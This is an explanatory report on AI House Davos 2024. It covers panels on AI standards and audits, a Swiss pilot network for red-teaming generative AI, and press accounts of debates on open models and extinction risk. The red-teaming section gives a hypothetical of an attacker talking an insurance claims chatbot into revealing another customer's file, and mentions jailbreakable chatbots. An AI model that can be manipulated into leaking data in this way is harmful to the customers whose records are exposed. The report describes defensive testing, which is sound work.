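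Gill returned in the evening for a panel on geopolitics with Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency; and Marie-Laure Salles, director of the Geneva Graduate Institute. The institute's *A pivotal session at AI House Davos 2024* (2024), published five days before the panel, listed questions including how AI shapes relations between states and how poorer countries, especially their women and young people, could take part in governing AI. The institute promised a recording, but no account of the answers has been found.

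Smith also spoke at the Forum's own session on AI regulation the following day. The World Economic Forum (2024) lists him with Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, Singapore's communications minister and the White House's science adviser. The AI House regulation panel had no government speaker of that rank. Despite its more senior government speakers, the Forum's panel also struggled with how far countries competing over AI could agree on standards, according to IAPP's *What a WEF conversation says about the AI governance debate*.

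The standards bodies later worked together more closely. The UN panel's final report, in September 2024, called for an exchange for sharing AI standards. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) describes a summit planned for Seoul as a direct response to the UN's appeal for governance through standards. In December 2025, ISO, the ITU and the International Electrotechnical Commission issued a joint statement in Seoul promising a narrower digital divide and standards for "trustworthy AI systems", according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The statement does not bind developers, because it covers only how the three bodies will write standards.

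### Standards and audits

The AI Act states duties in general terms, and authorities presume that a company has met those duties if it follows the matching European standard. Although the standards are voluntary, the people who write them therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice.

Hallensleben was on Monday evening's panel on governance, standardisation and certification. In *How standardisation brings AI trustworthiness into practice*, he lists himself as chair of JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Franziska Weindauer, another panellist, runs TÜV AI.Lab, which certification companies founded to develop criteria and test methods for AI systems, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Franziska Weindauer*. TÜV AI.Lab was also among the AI House's partners and sponsors. The other panellists were ISO head Sergio Mujica,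 Laure Willemin, Gary Marcus and Andrew Ng. The advertised theme contrasted "higher quality and reliability" with "questions of trust and ethical implementation". Marcus and Ng disagree in public about how much regulation AI needs, but no record survives of an exchange between them on the panel.

In an article written soon afterwards, *How International Standards can accelerate responsible AI innovation*, Mujica (2024) says that ISO's leaders had used several Davos sessions to argue for international standards. He particularly recommends ISO/IEC 42001, which he calls the first management system standard for AI. It sets out how an organisation should govern its AI, with attention to accountability, transparency and privacy, much as ISO 9001 does for quality. Two companion standards cover risk management and terminology.

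A certificate of this kind helps customers judge whether a supplier is well managed, but it doesn't show that a given model is safe. A company could assign every responsibility, document every decision and still release a chatbot that anyone can jailbreak. Mujica presents standards as a complement to regulation, which seems right for this standard.

Wednesday's roundtable on safety audits was more about testing the systems themselves. LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that checks AI models for businesses, led the roundtable, whose stated aim was to address the safety needs of companies adopting the latest AI. LatticeFlow lists ten participants, including Marcus, Zenner, Apostol Vassilev of the American standards agency NIST, Thomas Stauner of BMW, Matthias Bossardt of the accountancy firm KPMG and Matt Fredrikson of Carnegie Mellon.

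An unsigned summary on BrightTALK, a business webinar site, reports a consensus that standards and audits are essential. Participants stressed third-party assessments, especially in sensitive sectors such as finance, and wanted developers to build in safety from the start. The summary also cites a survey in which executives showed little confidence in AI. It doesn't cover what an auditor should measure, how much access the auditor needs or who should pay, though agreement on those points would have been more useful.

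The consensus is also unsurprising because LatticeFlow and KPMG, which were both represented, sell assessments, and Krause, another participant, co-founded LatticeFlow. Third-party audits can still be worthwhile, since a developer has even stronger reasons to assess its own model leniently.

LatticeFlow held further roundtables at the house. In 2025 Krause moderated one whose speakers included Weindauer, Bossardt and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (LatticeFlow, *AI House Davos 2025*, 2025). In its description of the next roundtable, LatticeFlow still noted a gap between the qualities that governance principles require, such as robustness and fairness, and the technical evidence that a system has them (*AI House Davos 2026*, 2026).

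An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any American state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audit requirement starts in 2028, four years after the roundtable, and no source connects the law to the roundtable.

### The red-teaming network

At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the Swiss foreign ministry and the ETH AI Center launched a pilot network for red-teaming generative AI, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before others do. The network was the core of their joint initiative, the Swiss Call for Trust and Transparency. Zwinggi (2024), a managing director of the Forum, wrote in *How Switzerland can take the lead in responsible AI development* that the initiative would focus on "tangible action rather than rhetoric".

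Microsoft (2024) announced it as a way to solve two problems: each company tested its models alone, and users often couldn't tell whether anyone had tested a system at all. The founders worried about biased or false output, misuse such as writing malware, legal trouble over copyright, and harmful advice.

For example, an insurer might fear that a customer could talk its claims chatbot into revealing someone else's file. The insurer would describe this scenario to the network, along with a threat model setting out who the attacker is and what they can do. Academic researchers would then test the attack on the model. They would tell the members first, so that the members could work on a remedy before the attack was made public. The attack and the ways of countering it would also go into a shared database, and the founders hoped that the work would help regulators develop standard tests.

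Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, both specialists in computer security and privacy, were the academic leads, and Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center coordinated the work.

Eight of the twelve members could reasonably be called "major tech companies", the term Microsoft's announcement uses for all of them. These were Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Hugging Face, IBM, Microsoft, SAP, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the telecoms company Swisscom. The other four were the drug maker Roche, Zurich Insurance Group, the appliedAI Institute for Europe, and the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.

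Including such members was sensible, because a drug maker or an insurer knows which failures would hurt its patients or customers. The bigger weakness was the absence of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, which had all accepted the need for safety testing at the Bletchley summit. Microsoft and AWS sold access to some of these companies' models, so researchers could perhaps have attacked those models anyway, but the developer would usually have to provide any lasting fix.

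Telling members first follows the practice for ordinary software, where researchers warn the manufacturer and publish once a fix is out. It works less well for language models. Programmers can often fix a software flaw completely, but if LeCun is right about jailbreaks, further training can't do the same for a model. Publication might therefore never be clearly safe. The announcement describes the network as "a fully transparent system" but sets no deadline for publication.

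No test result, report or database from the network has turned up in the almost three years since. The members may have shared findings among themselves, as the first stage of the plan allowed, but then the public and regulators outside the group would have gained nothing from them.

### Shared computing power

The founders of the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), the Swiss project for sharing supercomputers with researchers, were the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Swiss and Finnish national computing centres, the European research network ELLIS, and Data Science Africa, which trains and connects data scientists across Africa. The two computing centres contributed the supercomputers Alps and LUMI.

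ETH Zurich (2024) explained that researchers would propose a project and receive only resources that they could not otherwise get. In return, they would have to publish their results and be open about the model and its training data. The founders had not secured the money at launch. They planned to do so in 2024, while also drafting the rules and starting pilot projects, and to have the whole organisation in place by 2025.

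Accounts of the first project differ. Zwinggi wrote that it would be with the International Committee of the Red Cross. A few weeks later, *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024), from the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), reported three pilot projects with Data Science Africa to help farming withstand climate change. Another project, on checking the quality of weather data, was to follow.

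ICAIN continued after its launch. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* reports that a speaker at a later conference compared it to CERN, the shared European physics laboratory. A Swiss official also listed it among Switzerland's contributions to AI governance in a speech summarised in Digital Watch's *Welcome address*. Neither summary mentions a finished project, and no published results from the pilots have been found.

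## What reporters and participants said about the event

Journalists covering the week in Davos usually gave the AI House a sentence or two, mostly about the building and its guests. The moderator is the only journalist known to have described how speakers there got on with each other.

### The AI House in the news

The Washington Post, in a story that IOL republished, mentioned the house as a sign of what companies were now selling. It said that storefronts on the Promenade, which had recently advertised Web3, blockchain and crypto, now advertised AI. It quoted Dante Disparte of the crypto company Circle, who called the Promenade "a focus group for the next emerging tech wave". The Post also wrote that HPE and G42 had sponsored an AI house in a chalet-style building, where people could listen to LeCun, Tegmark and IBM's Arvind Krishna, but it didn't report anything the three said there.

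In a story carried by MarketBeat, the Associated Press recommended the house to anyone who wanted the "technical ins and outs" of AI. That description fits the panel on quantum machine learning better than most of the programme, which was about business, policy and social uses.

Jennifer Schenker, who edits The Innovator, focused more on the building's past. In 2022 it had been the "Russia War Crimes House", with an exhibition about the war in Ukraine. One participant wryly told her that the change of use "tells you everything you want to know" about where the world's attention had gone. But Russia was still fighting in Ukraine in January 2024. The change is limited evidence of the world's priorities, since a new tenant mainly shows who was willing to pay for the address.

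The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle called the house one of the week's most sought-after addresses. DW's *Can you really trust AI?* (2024) also quotes two people from the AI House agenda, but doesn't state where DW spoke to them. Ramayya Krishnan of Carnegie Mellon wanted every AI model to mark its output and every developer to release a tool for the public to read the mark. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, complained that developers would not say where their training data came from. He said most of it reflected a Western perspective, which made exporting the models "almost a form of imperialism".

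Axios did not mention AI House in either of its two round-ups, but it had its own events to cover at its Davos venue, Axios House. Axios' *In Davos, divided optimism about AI* quotes two people who were due to speak at AI House, the futurist Amy Webb and Gabriele Ricci of the drug maker Takeda.

No Swiss or German newspaper report of a specific exchange at the AI House has been found. Handelsblatt was a media partner, and its editor-in-chief, Sebastian Matthes, was on the agenda for Tuesday's dinner with Webb. The Swiss news agency Keystone-SDA quoted LeCun at length that week but named no session, so he could have made the remarks at the AI House, at the congress centre or in an interview.

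The remaining account is Reed Albergotti's Semafor article about the safety panel he moderated, which doesn't name the venue either. He contrasted the panel with celebrity events nearby, such as one where the musician will.i.am introduced an AI chatbot as the co-host of his radio show. He wrote that LeCun and Tegmark were "possibly a bit more productive" in person than on X, but reported almost nothing of what they argued. He had some interest in describing the panel favourably, because he had moderated it and was due back at AI House for a breakfast on Thursday.

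### The question about sexbots

The Associated Press story ends with an exchange at an unnamed "session featuring" LeCun. The moderator raised the possibility that people would use open-source technology to build "infinitely conversant sexbots", and LeCun replied that a few Silicon Valley companies must not control AI. The exchange may have taken place at the AI House, where LeCun was due on Tuesday for both the safety panel and a lunch about open-source AI.

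The exchange in fact took place at the Forum's own meeting. Thompson chaired the discussion, and his transcript in *WEF Panel* includes both the question about sexbots and LeCun's reply. The World Economic Forum's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* lists the panel in the official programme, and Digital Watch Observatory's *The Expanding Universe of Generative Models* (2024) gives the time as 3 p.m. on Tuesday, after both of LeCun's AI House sessions. The Forum's own transcript shortens the question to "sex bots" but has the same answer.

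The news story also left out the harder half of the question. Nicholas Thompson, who runs The Atlantic, asked LeCun to imagine a far more advanced version of Llama, Meta's family of open models, with bots so good that people stopped relating to each other. He asked whether there was any point at which LeCun would stop releasing the models. LeCun gave his usual argument that different cultures need open models to build their own systems. That argument is about who should decide, and LeCun didn't say whether he would ever stop releasing them.

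LeCun later qualified his position slightly. Daphne Koller, who runs the drug-discovery company Insitro, said that not every model had to be open and that she didn't think he was claiming otherwise. "No, I agree, I agree," he said. Koller was talking about companies that want to protect a competitive advantage, so his answer doesn't show that he would withhold a model because it was dangerous.

Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the same panel that the choice between open and closed models was not "a binary". Tegmark had said nearly the same at the AI House that morning, on a panel with Cohere's head of safety. But Gomez was defending companies' right to keep their models closed, and he thought a law forbidding open models would be wrong.

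Andrew Ng saw a "significantly greater risk of over-regulation than under-regulation" and said that in Washington he could almost feel the lobbying money being spent against open source. Kai-Fu Lee, whose company 01.AI builds open models, was "absolutely against regulation". All five speakers ran or worked for companies that develop or invest in AI, and none argued for legal limits on open models. The panel leaned towards open source, as Thompson had predicted, but that reflects the Forum's choice of speakers as much as opinion in Davos.

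### How often extinction came up

Several participants came away with the impression that people had stopped worrying about AI wiping out humanity. *AI On the Agenda at the World Economic Forum* (Ng, 2024), a letter to newsletter readers the following week, is the most specific account. Ng wrote that in "many hours of conversation about AI and regulations" he had heard only one person bring up human extinction, and that the conversation soon moved on. He was cautiously optimistic that the fear was fading. He thought misleading comparisons with nuclear weapons had driven the debate six months earlier.

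Ng had reasons to welcome this. He runs AI Fund, which backs AI start-ups, and teaches AI courses through his company DeepLearning.AI. Later in the letter he opposes testing, reporting and licensing requirements for open models, which he says big companies promote to avoid competing with free software. The risk of extinction is one of the main arguments for such requirements, so they become harder to defend if nobody takes it seriously. These interests don't mean that he miscounted. But his account of the lobbying is too simple, because Meta, one of the biggest companies in the field, was on his side.

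Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was blunter. The Swiss Times' *Europe fears losing touch with artificial intelligence* (2024), which carries the Keystone-SDA report, quotes him as saying that people had "wasted a lot of energy" on whether the world would end "next Tuesday" and whether robots with glowing red eyes would take over. This is a caricature, since Russell's worry about badly chosen objectives, for example, does not depend on robots or a specific date. Clegg did want some rules, such as labels on AI-generated images, though labels would have cost Meta far less than limits on the models it gave away. He told the Post it was "much healthier" for governments to examine AI's social effects early than to wait, as they had with social media.

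LeCun told the Swiss agency that regulating AI out of fear of superhuman intelligence was like regulating turbojets in 1925, before anyone had invented them. The comparison doesn't quite work, because several countries already required aircraft to have certificates of airworthiness by 1925, and jets later came under the same kind of system. LeCun's employer, Meta, was also trying to build what he considered too remote to regulate. In an interview with Time soon after Davos, he confirmed that his laboratory at Meta aimed for human-level intelligence. He objected only to calling it "artificial general intelligence", because he thinks human intelligence isn't general.

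LeCun and Clegg argued that the fear was mistaken, not that fewer people held it. Landay sat on a dozen panels that week, mostly with executives of large companies, and Stanford HAI's *Davos 2024* (2024) reports that he heard fewer conversations about superhuman or sentient AI running amok than the year before. He has no obvious commercial reason to play the subject down, so his support for Ng's impression is stronger evidence than Clegg's.

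Landay did not share Ng's satisfaction, because he thought people had also neglected what he calls the "real" risks, his four Ds of deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination and displacement of jobs. Someone had just used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to call voters in New Hampshire. Landay said disinformation campaigns that once took hundreds of people now needed two people and an AI system. He heard a great deal of fear of missing out. He also heard many participants praise attempts to regulate AI, although they didn't know how to write rules that would keep up with it.

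Landay has a stake as well. His own institute, which promotes "human-centered" AI, published the account, in which he calls for universities to have a larger part in developing the technology. He also describes four present-day harms as the real ones, so he has already taken a side on how much attention extinction deserves.

The Post agreed with Landay that "far-off fears" had receded, but said worries about concrete hazards had replaced them. It reported that heads of state, billionaires and chief executives shared an anxiety about misinformation, jobs and inequality. Axios' *At Davos, businesses look to move from talk to action on AI* (2024) instead reported that executives "brimmed with optimism". The two outlets had mostly talked to different people, with the Post quoting many politicians and officials and Axios focusing on companies that were buying or selling AI. One of those companies,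 the consultancy Accenture, had more than 150 people signed up for its 45-minute AI workshops before the week began.

### What was said on stage

On Tuesday the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, raised loss of control on the Forum's main stage. He said that people must control machines "instead of having the machines control us" and that AI development needed a red line, but he didn't say where it should be. Russell was due to lead his roundtable on red lines at the AI House the same day, but no source connects it to Li's remarks.

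The AI House also invited Russell and Tegmark, two of the best-known people who warn about human extinction from AI. Its agenda lists Russell three times and Tegmark once. Imagination in Action also advertises a Davos panel with both of them and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture and shares their concern.

An invitation shows only that the organisers thought a speaker worth hearing or likely to draw a crowd. They billed Tegmark's panel as a look at the risks "without the hype", and no title or subtitle on the agenda contains the words "extinction", "existential" or "superintelligence". Lakera's *AI Safety Unplugged* quotes only one of Tegmark's remarks on risk, a warning about deepfakes. If that is representative, a listener counting mentions of extinction, as Ng did, might have heard none even from Tegmark's panel.

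LatticeFlow wrote that the Forum had made AI safety "a central theme". It meant the safety of companies' use of AI, so its account and Ng's can both be true, though they seem to conflict.

### Why private conversations are a poor measure

Ng heard one person mention extinction, but he doesn't say how many people he talked to. If he talked to 50 and only one (2%) was worried and said so, he would hear about extinction once. If ten (20%) were worried and each had a one in ten chance of mentioning it, he would also expect to hear about it once. So we can't tell from his count what share of people were worried.

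People had good reasons not to mention it to Ng. Two months earlier Ng, LeCun, Tegmark and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had quarrelled on X, partly about how to regulate AI, as Marcus recounts in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*. Anyone who had followed the quarrel already knew Ng's views. A chief executive who had ten minutes with him would also probably ask how to use a chatbot at work, even if she feared AI's long-term effects.

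Views of AI also depend on where people come from. Axios cited a survey in 31 countries that found more trust in AI and more enthusiasm for it in emerging economies. Zeblon Vilakazi, who heads Wits University in Johannesburg, said that people at the "bleeding edge" see dangers, while those at the receiving end see only opportunity. Someone who spent the week mainly with executives of large Western companies would miss much of this.

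Asking everyone the same question is a better way to measure opinion. The Politico debate in Davos polled its audience before and after the arguments, and opinion moved towards closed models, which Ng's letter would not lead one to expect. But this was a single self-selected audience, and the question was not about extinction. The Forum's annual risk survey ranked misinformation first for the next two years, but few people expect AI to cause human extinction that soon. Neither result shows whether fear of extinction had declined since 2023.

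Albergotti returned to the subject in January 2025. In Semafor (2025) he headed his note "Why Davos isn't panicked enough about AI".
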